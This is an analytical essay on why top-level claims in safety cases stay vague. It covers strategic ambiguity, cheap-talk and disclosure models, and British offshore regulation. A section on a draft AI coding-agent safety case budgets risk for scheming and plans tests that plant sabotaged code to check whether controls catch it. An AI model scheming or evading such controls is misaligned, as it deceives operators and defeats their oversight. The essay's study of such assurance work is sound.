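# Why top-level safety claims stay vague: organizational and regulatory incentives

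## What is a top-level safety claim, and when is it vague?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, the operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and military aircraft write safety cases, and a regulator examines them. The top-level claim is the single statement that the rest of the safety case has to support. A typical one is "the system is acceptably safe to operate in its context". This claim is vague because it is hard to name a finding that would contradict it. The vagueness may have a mundane cause, but it may also benefit the organization by easing regulatory approval, limiting its legal liability, or covering for a decision managers had already made.

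The method was formalized in Britain and has since spread to carmaking, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the regulator of British military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority, reduces a safety case to five questions. What is the system and where will it operate? What could go wrong? How bad could that be? What has the operator done about it, or what could the operator do? What happens if things go wrong anyway?

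The argument runs from the top-level claim, through sub-claims, down to evidence. In the manual's worked example, the claim that an aircraft is acceptably safe splits into two sub-claims, that the aircraft is safe to operate (airworthiness) and that its crews operate it safely. Safe operation depends partly on competent aircrew, meaning crew who are qualified, in current practice and periodically assessed. An inspector can check current practice in a pilot's logbook, so the evidence at the bottom is fairly firm. But how much a gap in the logbooks should matter depends on what the owner committed to in the top-level claim.

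The ISO (2022) standard on assurance cases, the wider family to which safety cases belong, does not restrict the choice of top-level claim or set requirements for the quality of a case's contents. It does require a clear definition of each term, unless the term is a declared parameter or generally accepted. "Acceptably safe" might count as generally accepted, so a case could comply with the standard and still have a vague top-level claim.

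### Who writes the case, and under what kind of rule

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) found that, across six British industries, the company that runs or makes the system writes the safety case, independent assessors usually challenge the argument and evidence, and the regulator can withhold or withdraw permission to operate. Acceptance is the regulator's formal decision that a case is good enough for operation to start or continue. Arrangements vary. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organization and the airline each argue for their own part. The Ministry of Defence both creates the risk and regulates it, so it keeps the Military Aviation Authority organizationally separate from the commanders who own the cases.

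Before 1974, most British safety law was prescriptive. Officials wrote rules for each industry, usually after accidents, that specified how operators had to control known risks. An operator showed that it was safe by showing that it had followed the rules. Keeping the rules up to date with technology proved impractical, and the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 moved towards goal-setting regulation, in which the law sets an outcome and the operator shows how it meets it. The Act did not require safety cases, which nuclear licensing had required since 1965, but they became a common way to show this. Offshore operators were formally required to produce them in 1992. An explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform had killed 167 people in 1988, and a public inquiry under Lord Cullen had recommended the change. Cullen thought a safety case should primarily assure the operator itself,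 and secondarily the regulator.

Under a prescriptive rule, the regulator chooses the terms on which inspectors will judge the operator, while a goal-based rule leaves the operator to choose many of them. The goal itself can also be vague, so some of the vagueness in a top-level claim may come from the law. Under British law, for example, the test is whether an operator has brought risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Sujan and colleagues report that the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace-safety regulator, acknowledged difficulties with "reasonably practicable" under the rules for major chemical hazards.

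### A five-part test

A test result describes how a system performed. A safety claim adds a judgement that the performance is good enough, a point that *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) makes about AI but which holds for aircraft too. Judgements of this kind can still be exact. Five questions show whether one is:

- Does the claim state the harm?
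- Does it state the setting, meaning the system, its use and the period covered?
- Does it set a limit, a level of risk above which the claim would be false?
- Does it state how confident its writers are?
- Does it state what finding would overturn it?

A claim that leaves any of these five questions open is vague in that respect, so a claim can be more or less vague. The test applies to the claim together with any definitions its writers attach, because all five answers rarely fit in one sentence.

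Practitioners already look for most of this. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the British professional network the Safety-Critical Systems Club, lists scope, acceptability criteria, confidence and limits of validity among the things a case should communicate. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar set: the property claimed, the system, its environment, the duration and the confidence. They also wanted an account of what observed behaviour would make the case invalid.

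The stock claim, "the system is acceptably safe to operate in its context", is vague. It doesn't specify the harm, which could be deaths, injuries or the loss of the machine. It also doesn't specify the context, how much risk is acceptable, or how much confidence the claim should carry. Even a crash would not refute it, because accepting a risk means accepting that the bad outcome will sometimes happen.

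The Military Aviation Authority treats this form only as a starting point, and warns that an argument built on it will almost certainly fail until the owner defines the system, the operation, the environment and "acceptably safe". The person accountable for the risk to life must settle what "acceptably safe" means by confirming that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and "tolerable" after weighing the remaining risk against the reward. The definition therefore depends on two further terms, each of which needs its own argument.

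The second claim comes from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which contains a draft safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. The safety case is for letting an AI coding agent write the company's software. Its top-level claim, C0, is that the probability of the agent causing "unacceptable harm" over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000.

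A definition directly beneath the sentence specifies "unacceptable harm" as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products made with the agent. Without that definition, the claim would look vague despite its number. A single non-fatal injury therefore doesn't count, but a death years later from code the agent wrote during the three months seems to. The claim also applies only to an agent with a specific model version, surrounding software and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent loses the right to merge code until engineers have validated the agent again.

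Because the limit is a number, the writers can divide it. They allot 1 in 20,000 to harm involving human malice and 1 in 20,000 to harm without it. They split the second share equally between mistakes and scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its operator does not share. The shares add up as long as every scenario falls into exactly one branch. The scheming branch splits again, into harm through product code and harm by other routes, but the draft gives the whole 1 in 40,000 to product code, leaving nothing for the other routes. Readers can catch this flaw by adding the shares, which they could not do if the top-level claim were only "acceptably safe." The writers note that they have not yet set the shares within the scheming branch.

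C0 falls short on confidence. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge in their list of open objections that the case contains no derivation of the 1-in-10,000 figure and no assessment of confidence in it. Doubt about a probability of harm can add more to the overall risk than the probability itself. Suppose the writers were 90% sure that the risk was 1 in 10,000, and thought that if they were wrong it was 1 in 100. The overall chance of harm would be 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 900, roughly eleven times the figure in the claim.

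The answer to the fifth question is mixed. One qualifying death that investigators traced to the agent would come close to refuting C0, but an uneventful quarter would be almost no evidence for it. It would take about 30,000 harm-free quarters, or 7,500 years, for the record alone to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. In practice, the case for or against C0 depends on its sub-claims. The writers list specific doubts about these and plan tests, such as planting sabotaged code to see whether the controls catch it, but they have not yet set the detection rate the controls must reach.

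None of this makes C0 true. The team had not yet gathered the evidence for its new controls, and it changed the decision at stake from deploying the agent to funding further work. A claim's precision doesn't determine whether it is well supported or whether the system it describes is safe.

### Four explanations for a vague claim

RobotCorp's safety case also shows that a safety claim can be vague without pressure from a product launch, a regulator or a possible lawsuit. The case came out of a twelve-week research trial that faced none of these. For scheming harms that do not pass through product code, the draft claims only that the risk is "controlled to an acceptable residual risk". This claim is vague because, as the draft states, the team had developed that branch only in outline.

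One explanation for a vague claim is that its writers don't know enough to make it precise. New technology has no long accident record to base a limit on, and for one of RobotCorp's controls the team found no earlier practice to calibrate a target against. A related explanation is that the writers could choose a threshold but think someone else should, as when Google DeepMind left the meaning of "severe harm" to society.

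Lack of skill is another explanation for vague claims. Sujan and colleagues describe inexperience among both companies and regulators, and say it can lead to safety cases that are too complex, lack focus and exist mainly for compliance. Audits by the Military Aviation Authority found that people in British military aviation had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case. Reviewers' skill matters too. Among the DeepMind reviewers, those with more experience in AI and safety assurance tended to spot problems more readily on first reading.

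Top-level claims can also be vague because writers copy them. The Military Aviation Authority refuses to issue a template because people might fill it in with little critical thought, but the stock claim is already close to the textbook definition of a safety case with the blanks unfilled. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which catalogues types of claim, describes the claim of acceptable safety as a placeholder for more specific subclaims. A writer who follows that pattern isn't hiding anything, as long as they go on to supply the subclaims.

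The remaining explanation is that someone benefits from the vagueness. In strategic ambiguity, people leave wording open on purpose because the openness serves them. In a milder form, the vagueness is unintentional. People who want a project to go ahead tend to look for support for the conclusion they already hold, which is confirmation bias, and may never notice that their claim is worded so that it cannot fail. SCSC warns of this pull towards supporting evidence. The explanations can also combine, as when an engineer innocently copies a phrase that survived because it once suited somebody else.

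All four can produce the same sentence, so you can't tell them apart from the wording alone, though earlier drafts sometimes help. If an early draft contained a limit and a later one does not, the writers evidently had a figure and knew how to state it, which is evidence against ignorance and lack of skill. The deletion does not quite prove that someone removed the limit to gain an advantage, since a conscientious reviewer might have cut a number that the evidence didn't support. The reason given for the change is more informative than the change itself. A written instruction to avoid figures, or to prefer "acceptable" to anything measurable, is stronger evidence, especially if it comes from people whose job is to win approval or limit liability.

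If a developer has precise figures internally but publishes vague ones, that also rules out ignorance as the reason for the vagueness. The reason could still be security or commercial secrecy, but the DeepMind reviewers suggest a way to check. A developer with legitimate grounds for withholding evidence can still say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted outsiders.

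Patterns across many claims can also help show why they are vague. If organizations copy each other's wording, those with quite different risks will use nearly identical phrases. If writers don't know enough, their claims will be vague wherever knowledge is thin, regardless of who benefits. If they benefit from vagueness, they will describe flattering results exactly and the rest loosely. If they lack skill, training should make their claims more precise. Innocent explanations become less plausible when a claim stays vague after a competent reviewer has pointed out the gap and the writers have the data to fill it.

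Safety cases are usually confidential, as Sujan and colleagues note, and drafts and internal emails are probably more so. Outsiders tend to see these documents when something has gone wrong and an inquiry or a court can demand them, as happened after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The evidence on motive therefore comes disproportionately from organizations whose systems failed.

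## What does an organization gain from ambiguous wording?

Researchers have studied what organizations gain from vague wording since the 1980s. In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that his field was wrong to treat clarity as the measure of good communication. People at work have several goals, some of which conflict, and a clear statement can serve one at the expense of the rest. He coined the term "strategic ambiguity" and thought the practice essential to organizing.

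*Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023) explains that Eisenberg considered a message ambiguous to the extent that people could interpret it differently from how the speaker meant it. By this definition, a long technical definition can be ambiguous, while "acceptably safe" can be clear to an operator and an inspector who have worked out its meaning over twenty years. That claim would still be vague under the five-part test, and the inspector's successor would probably find it vague too. Eisenberg later admitted that his definition had proved difficult to study, since a researcher would need to know what both sides had in mind.

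### What each signatory gets

Suppose an engineer, a manager, a lawyer and a regulator all have to sign the claim that a new train-control system is "acceptably safe to operate in its context". Eisenberg thought ambiguity helped people with different aims agree, because they could accept an abstract statement while still differing on the specifics. The engineer may think "acceptably safe" means that the system failed less often in testing than the old one. The manager may think it means safe enough to open the line in May. The lawyer may think it means that the company has fixed every defect it knows of, and the regulator may think it means that the operator has reduced risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If the claim were "fewer than one death per billion passenger journeys", any of them might hesitate to sign. The engineer might not have the data, and the lawyer might not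 want the company to put an expected number of deaths in writing.

Denis and colleagues found something similar in a 2011 study of a hospital merger, which Cappellaro and colleagues describe. People deliberately removed details from early versions of a principle about which services each site would provide, so that everyone would be comfortable signing it. The parties later grew frustrated that nobody had settled who would get which resources.

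A group can often act on a vague strategy even though its members interpret it differently. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010), in *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests*, followed a British business school for three years as it pursued a goal of "internationalization" that nobody had defined precisely. Different groups sometimes used the goal to argue for their own interests and sometimes to accommodate the school's. They never agreed on one meaning, but they acted together, at least for a while. Differing interpretations are more dangerous in a safety claim. If the engineer has in mind an accident rate ten times higher than the regulator does, the regulator may approve a system she would reject if she knew the engineer's figure.

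Ambiguity also makes change easier, because an organization can change its goal without rewording the claim. The railway could run its trains closer together or replace a software module without revising its top-level claim. RobotCorp's C0 is too specific to allow this. Avoiding a new argument saves time and money, but the operator may never check whether the change was safe.

Whether this flexibility is useful seems to depend on what people need the document for. *The Burden of Ambiguity*, a study of a democratic cooperative called Owen's House, found that vague bylaws let members reinterpret the cooperative's goals when it needed to change, but vague job descriptions made key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis. According to Cappellaro and colleagues, Gioia and colleagues make a similar distinction between stages of a change. A vague vision helps managers launch it, but people need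 more precise goals once they have to carry it out. By that reasoning, a vague claim could be reasonable in an early design review but a poor basis for running trains.

Eisenberg's remaining function of ambiguity is to preserve privileged positions by amplifying what readers already think of a source. If the railway has a good record, the regulator may read "acceptably safe" strictly and assume the railway does too. Publishing a figure would put that trust at risk. Inside the company, ambiguity benefits whoever decides what the phrase means on a given day, who is more likely to be the manager than the engineer.

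Part of this protection is deniability. Evans (2009), reviewing Eisenberg's collected essays, mentions Eisenberg's example of Oliver North, the US officer who used "plausible denial" when he testified to Congress in the 1980s. An organization that leaves interpretation to its readers can later disown any reading that threatens it. After a collision, the railway could say that it had never ruled out collisions and had only called the risk acceptable. The manager could say that he never meant the engineers to skip a test. Such a denial can work within the company, whether or not it would work in court. Cappellaro and colleagues quote Munro's 1995 observation that when managers keep things ambiguous, their subordinates risk being blamed for misreading them.

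Later research has found all these uses in practice. *Strategic ambiguity* (Selivanovskikh, Giardino and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 empirical studies and identified four aims: collaboration, flexibility, control, and the protection of reputation and legal position. The tactics include using vague wording to satisfy regulators' expectations and avoiding definite statements that could create liability. The gains tended to come early, and the studies reported mistrust, fragmented effort and an inability to decide anything when the ambiguity went on for long. Because the review included only articles that treated ambiguity in Eisenberg's sense, it can show what vague wording is good for but not how often people choose it for that reason.

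### Who can use the openness

The four signatories know that the phrase is open to interpretation, but the passengers, who bear most of the risk, probably don't. Paul and Strbiak's *The Ethics of Strategic Ambiguity* (1997) took up this kind of objection, and Cappellaro and colleagues cite it on what ambiguity means ethically for an organization's different stakeholders, especially in a crisis. Ulmer and Sellnow argued the same year that ambiguity is acceptable when a speaker offers alternative views based on complete and unbiased data, and unethical when the speaker uses partial or biased data to make it harder for people to judge for themselves. They found that tobacco executives had done the latter. Eisenberg himself, writing with two colleagues in 2013, accepted that people use strategic ambiguity to escape blame.

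By Ulmer and Sellnow's test, a vague top-level claim could be ethical if the operator let the people affected read all the evidence behind it, good and bad. This defends some vague claims, but safety cases are usually confidential, so passengers can't look up the evidence they would need to tell what the claim means.

Eisenberg acknowledged that critics also faulted him for neglecting power. Annette Markham's 1996 study of Far End Design, a small design company, illustrates this concern. The company's managers described tasks and projects ambiguously to encourage creativity. According to the summary in the Institute for PR's *Topic: Ambiguous Communication*, employees wanted direction and could not get it, but when they worked on their own initiative, managers gave them humiliating and sometimes vicious feedback. The employees accepted their managers' interpretation of the message rather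 than exploring others, and persuaded themselves that this was natural.

Far End Design was one small firm with unusually harsh managers, so the study can't show how common this is, but the contrast with the business school suggests that employees' autonomy matters. Academics have a good deal of it, and no manager at the school could impose a reading of "internationalization". Far End's employees had no such protection. An engineer in a safety department may be in either position. If she can refuse to sign, she can use the vagueness of "acceptably safe" to insist on a strict reading. If her manager decides on her promotion, the phrase will probably mean what the manager wants, and she would be better off with a number she could point to.

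### Risk information that nobody meant to hide

All of this assumes that someone in the organization knows the risk and chooses how to word it, which isn't always true. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, reviewed research on why safety in many industries has stopped improving and why companies with excellent records still have disasters. They argue that ordinary bureaucracy can produce "inadvertent risk secrecy". Information fails to move up, down or across the organization, staff have reasons to hold back bad news and report low numbers, and paperwork replaces risk assessment.

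Suppose a maintenance crew notices that a signal relay sticks on cold mornings. The crew frees it each time and logs the fault as resolved, so the supervisor's monthly report shows no open defects. The person drafting the top-level claim sees a clean record and writes "acceptably safe" in good faith. An investigator who later compared the drafts would find no suspicious deletion, because even the first draft didn't mention the fault.

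Dekker and Pitzer list the safety case, along with the completed audit and the probability calculation, among the exercises after which an organization regards risk as under control. They say that many such exercises produce "fantasy documents", which leave out much of the situation they represent and soon become obsolete. They add that this kind of risk control sometimes seems to have drifted towards managing the organization's liabilities if something goes wrong. These are passing remarks in a broad review, and Dekker and Pitzer did not examine a sample of safety cases to see how many fit the description. They give a more concrete example from BP, which warned in 2008 that it had too many risk processes and that these had become too complicated to manage. Two years later its Macondo well blew out and killed 11 people, after six years of supposedly injury-free performance.

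Asking for numbers doesn't necessarily solve this problem. When bonuses and contracts depend on injury counts, people have a reason not to report injuries. Dekker and Pitzer cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, which found that sites reporting fewer incidents tended to have higher fatality rates (a correlation of −0.82). Underreporting may be the reason, though a correlation can't establish that. If it is, a precise claim based on incident reports could mislead a regulator more than a vague one.

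### The cheap-talk model

Economists explain vagueness differently. In their account, the speaker knows the exact truth but can't state it precisely, because nobody would believe a precise statement. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this for "cheap talk", messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't check. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of teaching notes, solves a simple version that fits a safety claim fairly well.

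Let m be how safe a system is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The developer knows m. The reader, perhaps a regulator, doesn't, and has to choose a level of trust, y. The reader wants y to equal m, while the developer wants it to equal m + b, where the bias b is how much safer than the truth the developer would like the system to look. Both sides know b, and each loses the square of the distance between y and the value it wants.

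Exact reports are not credible. If the reader believed them, a developer with m = 0.60 and a bias of 0.05 would report 0.65. The reader can work this out and would stop taking the figures at face value. The developer can still be believed if it only says which of several ranges m falls into, because to exaggerate it would have to claim at least the next range up, which might bring it more trust than it wanted.

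A reader who believes that m is in a certain range will set y at the midpoint of that range. The ranges must also give the developer no reason to lie. This means that a developer exactly on the boundary between two ranges has to be indifferent between the two messages, which is true when its target, the boundary plus b, lies halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundaries are a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to 1, the condition is:

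aᵢ + b = ½ × [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

It rearranges to:

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it, so the messages get vaguer as the news gets better. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b. This sum must equal 1 and w must be positive, so the maximum number of messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

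If b = 1/20, three messages give 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/20 = 0.6, which is below 1. Four would give 1.2, so the developer can send at most three distinguishable messages. The lowest range has a width of (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and each higher range is 0.2 wider than the one below it.

| Message | Range of m | Width | Reader's trust (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least safe | 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middling | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
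| Safest | 0.47 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The "safest" message covers more than half the scale, although the developer wants to exaggerate by only a twentieth of it. A developer whose system is at 0.50 sends the same message as one whose system is at 0.95, and the reader trusts both systems at 0.73, which is too much for the mediocre system and too little for the excellent one.

Cutting the bias to 1/100 allows seven messages, but the top one still covers about a quarter of the scale. At b = 1/4, even two messages are too many, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 1/4 is exactly 1. The reader then learns nothing from the developer and sets y at 0.5 regardless of the message. More generally, Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that there is always an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and the reader ignores them. The three-message result is the best the two sides can do at b = 1/20, and they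 may do worse.

In this model, vagueness leaves the developer worse off. With three messages, the reader's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if the reader learned nothing. The developer's average loss is always the reader's plus b², so here it is about 0.018. If the developer could commit in advance to reporting m exactly, its average loss would fall to 0.0025, so before it knows how safe its system will be, it would prefer precision too. It ends up vague because it has no way to make precise claims believable. The reader isn't fooled on average, but both sides are worse off because information is lost. Eisenberg's organizations, by contrast, gain from ambiguity because their readers come away with different ideas.

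Applying this model to safety claims is only an illustration. The model treats safety as a single number that the developer knows, which rules out honest uncertainty. It also assumes that lying carries no penalty, whereas a company that falsifies a safety case may face one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* is one attempt to add such penalties to the theory. The model may also overstate how much a developer's claims can convey. A developer that has already scheduled a launch may want acceptance however unsafe the system is, and Wolitzky points out that no message can be informative when the speaker always wants a yes from a yes-or-no decision.

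Some statements can be credible even from a biased speaker. Jiang describes work by Morgan and Stocken (2003) on stock analysts, whom investors suspect of favouring the companies they cover. Investors can believe an analyst's bad news but can't fully believe the good news. By analogy, "this system is not ready" would be more believable from a developer than "this system is very safe". Comparisons from a biased speaker can also be credible. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who wants to sell one and doesn't mind which. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better. A developer might similarly be believed about which of two hazards is worse, even if its overall assurance of safety was not. Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are, however.

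### When silence counts against the speaker

In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom independently studied speakers who can withhold evidence but can't lie, because the listener can check whatever they show. The result is almost the opposite of the result for cheap talk. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

Suppose each developer can either prove its safety level m to the reader or say nothing, and the reader at first assumes that silent developers are average, at 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 then gains by proving its m. Only those below 0.5 stay silent, so the reader should lower the estimate for silent developers to 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by disclosing too, and the estimate falls again. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the reader takes silence to mean the worst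 possible safety and every developer with anything better has disclosed it.

Vague statements unravel in the same way. If a developer proves only that m is "at least 0.6", a sceptical reader will assume it is exactly 0.6, since a developer with 0.8 would have proved 0.8. The same reader would take "acceptably safe" to mean "only just acceptable", so any developer with better evidence would make its system look less safe by using the phrase.

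In a real safety case, a developer can prove much of the evidence at the bottom of the argument, but the judgement at the top is harder to prove and closer to cheap talk. A regulator who can demand the test results may also be able to punish vagueness that the public, reading only a summary, has to accept.

Unravelling fails if readers aren't sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the theory in laboratory experiments and found that receivers did not think badly enough of senders who withheld information, so senders did not always disclose. The experiments show that scepticism isn't automatic even in a simple game, though safety regulators, who were not the subjects, may be more suspicious by training.

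It also fails if disclosure would harm the speaker, for example by revealing trade secrets or security weaknesses. And it can fail when speakers don't know what their audience wants. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that silence may then be the safest choice, since a disclosure that pleases one reader could put off another. They also cite a study by Bederson and colleagues in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones disclosed theirs to stand out from those below them. A customer who assumed the worst of every silent restaurant would have been wrong about the best ones.

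For safety claims, though, the most important exception is probably honest ignorance. If some developers have no measurement, the reader can't tell them apart from those hiding a bad one. Suppose half of all developers know their m and can prove it, and the other half don't know it. The reader's estimate for a silent developer is then about 0.41, an average over the ignorant, at 0.5, and the concealers, all below 0.41. A developer that knows its system is at 0.2 can say nothing and be treated as if it were twice as safe. If nine in ten developers had the measurement, the estimate for a silent developer would fall to about 0.24, and concealing a result of 0.2 would gain the developer very little.

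## Does a vague claim pass a regulator more easily?

Vagueness didn't prevent British offshore regulators from accepting safety cases. In theory, a regulator who can demand evidence should assume the worst of a vague claim. The British regulators have had that power since 1993, but they refused none of the safety cases submitted in the first round, even though they had found a general lack of meaningful standards for safety equipment. Vagueness may have suited both sides. This doesn't show that vague cases passed more easily than precise ones would have. Few safety cases are public, and nobody seems to have compared the two.

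### What the regulator accepts

After Piper Alpha, the government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, sets out what each installation's safety case had to demonstrate under the 1992 regulations. The operator had to show that it had a management system good enough to keep it within the law, and adequate auditing arrangements. It also had to show that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and reduced them to the lowest level reasonably practicable (ALARP).

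These requirements settle two parts of the five-part test for the operator. The regulations define a major accident, and the setting is the installation. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reproduces the 1992 definition, which covers fatal fires and explosions, major structural damage and helicopter collisions, among other events. But ALARP isn't a fixed level of risk, and nothing on Paterson's list obliges the operator to state its confidence or what would overturn the claim. An operator could comply fully with the regulations and still leave three of the five questions open.

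Operators still wrote long safety cases. Shell's ran to 300 or 400 pages and cost £1 million to £1.5 million each, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994). Thompson and Taylor, both safety consultants, describe cases of 800 to 1,000 pages and attribute much of the length to the regulator's specialists, who each want detail on their own subject. One may want the orifice size of a relief valve, another the protection fitted to the generators. Operators therefore have good reason to describe equipment exactly, but apparently much less reason to be exact about the conclusion those details support.

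The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE's) *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how inspectors assessed a safety case. An inspector with a concern usually discussed it informally with the operator, then sent an Issue Note. A Level 1 note meant HSE could not accept the case until the operator resolved the issue, and a Level 2 note meant the issue might prevent acceptance. A case manager then made a recommendation to senior managers, who made the decision. HSE promised not to reject any case before the operator had a chance to answer its notes, and an operator whose case was rejected could ask the heads of HSE to review the decision.

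Acceptance doesn't guarantee that an installation is safe. Cullen thought nobody could expect a regulator to take direct responsibility for day-to-day safety management. Mike Baily, an HSE inspector, warned against treating acceptance as the end of the project, since offshore practice could easily drift from what the case had promised. Operators at first had to resubmit their cases every three years. New regulations in 2005 replaced this with a thorough review every five years, and Thompson and Taylor say acceptance now lasts for the life of the installation. Once a case is accepted, the regulator can comment only on material changes and on failures to follow the case, so a vague claim that passes once may never face another formal decision.

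HSE used to decide alone, but *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* give the decision to HSE and the Secretary of State jointly. Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* gives the joint body's current name as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator.

### The first round

Operators had until 30 November 1993 to submit cases for existing installations. The Oil & Gas Journal counted 215, all on time except one from Norway that arrived a day late. HSE counted 216, all on time. HSE then had two years to assess them, after which running an installation without an accepted case would be illegal.

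*U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) reported that HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations by that deadline and refused none. It had accepted only 89 by the end of March 1995, so the other 136 acceptances came in the last eight months. HSE also used the number of acceptances as a principal measure of how well it and the industry were implementing the system. A regulator that faces a deadline and counts acceptances has a reason to settle for less than it would like. But acceptances may have sped up because inspectors had practice by then and operators knew what HSE tended to object to.

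Baily explains that HSE accepted many cases on the basis of a continuing programme of work, because operators did not have time to finish all the improvements they needed to reach ALARP. Some programmes covered improvements to the analysis as well as to the hardware. For those installations, the claim that risk was ALARP was partly a forecast. By 1996 the market had changed, the industry was cutting costs, and operators were reconsidering some of the measures they had promised. Inspectors had to assess their arguments for alternatives.

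HSE did push back, issuing 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes by March 1995. The owner of one drilling rig withdrew its case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain after HSE objected that it hadn't shown the risks to be tolerable and wasn't committed to upgrading the rig. That was close to a refusal but isn't counted as one. In a small sample of cases, about 10% of the notes led to tangible safety improvements, 45% to a clearer argument and 45% to extra information. Inspectors were evidently willing to query an argument they found unclear, so vagueness could take up more of an operator's time. The sample doesn't show whether operators were clarifying their top-level claims or details lower down.

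The best evidence that vague statements passed the regulator comes from performance standards, which specify what a piece of safety equipment must do, such as how quickly a valve must close. In 1995 HSE listed a "lack of meaningful performance standards" among the problems common to production, drilling and accommodation installations, especially for fire and gas detection. It left the problem to new regulations on fire and explosion and to industry working groups, and did not refuse any safety case over it. Baily wrote in 1996 that the industry was still finding it hard to set measurable standards. About a decade later HSE inspected some 100 installations in a project called Key Programme 3. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor 2011) quotes HSE's finding that performance standards at many of them were still generic, with nothing an inspector could measure. One operator used the same standard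 on all its installations although their equipment differed.

The top-level claim depends on these standards, even though they are far more detailed. If nobody has specified how fast a valve must close, a slow valve can't count against the claim that risk is ALARP. Lack of skill could explain much of this, since the rules were new in 1995 and Key Programme 3 found severe shortages of engineering skills, but that explanation is weaker after ten years' notice.

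### What vagueness spares each side

HSE analysed 13 cases in which operators did estimate the yearly risk of death on an installation, before and after planned improvements. Seven of the installations started above 1 in 1,000, the level the offshore industry has typically treated as the most a worker should face. The improvements were expected to bring six of them below it. The seventh, a small platform that normally has no crew, stayed at about 1 in 190. Its operator had a possible defence, because the estimates assume continuous exposure and nobody lives on such a platform. If the operator had written only "the risk is ALARP", it would not have had a figure to defend.

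The regulations gave operators another reason to avoid exact commitments, because they made it an offence not to follow an accepted safety case. If a case says that the shutdown valves will close within 30 seconds, an inspector can show a breach by timing them, but if it says that they will close "promptly", the inspector has to argue about what that means. By 1996 inspectors had already used their enforcement powers to make an operator keep a commitment about passing on hazard information. An operator that revised an exact claim after a change to the installation might also have to seek a new acceptance, if the revision made the case materially different.

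The regulator's gain from a vague claim is harder to document. Suppose HSE had accepted a claim that workers on a platform faced a risk of death below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the platform then exploded. People would ask how HSE had checked the figure. If HSE had instead accepted a claim that the risk was ALARP, it could say that it had judged the operator's arrangements and that the operator had always been responsible for the risk.

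Vague wording might also let the regulator avoid a refusal that it lacks the staff to defend. In late 1995 a refusal meant shutting down an installation. HSE would have had to give its reasons, go through a review if the operator asked for one, and argue with the company. Paterson says that the industry in general knew much more about its technology than any regulator. The regulator can hardly accept a case as it stands if the evidence shows that the installation exceeds a limit set in the claim, but if the claim is vague, it can bargain for improvements and then accept the case.

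This is an inference from HSE's position. Neither HSE's evaluation nor Baily's account shows officials reasoning this way, and the burden of proof counts against the inference. The operator has to show that its installation is safe, so HSE can refuse an unclear case without proving that the installation is dangerous.

### Steinzor's critique

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, some experts wanted the United States to adopt safety cases. Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, opposed the idea, partly because British offshore cases are confidential. Only the company, its consultants, the regulator and sometimes a worker representative may see a whole case, whereas American pollution permits are public. Outsiders therefore can't check what an operator and an inspector have agreed to treat as "reasonably practicable". Steinzor also suspects that the cases are too abstract to affect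 how crews maintain equipment, but she presents this as a hypothesis because confidentiality kept her from seeing how operators typically write them.

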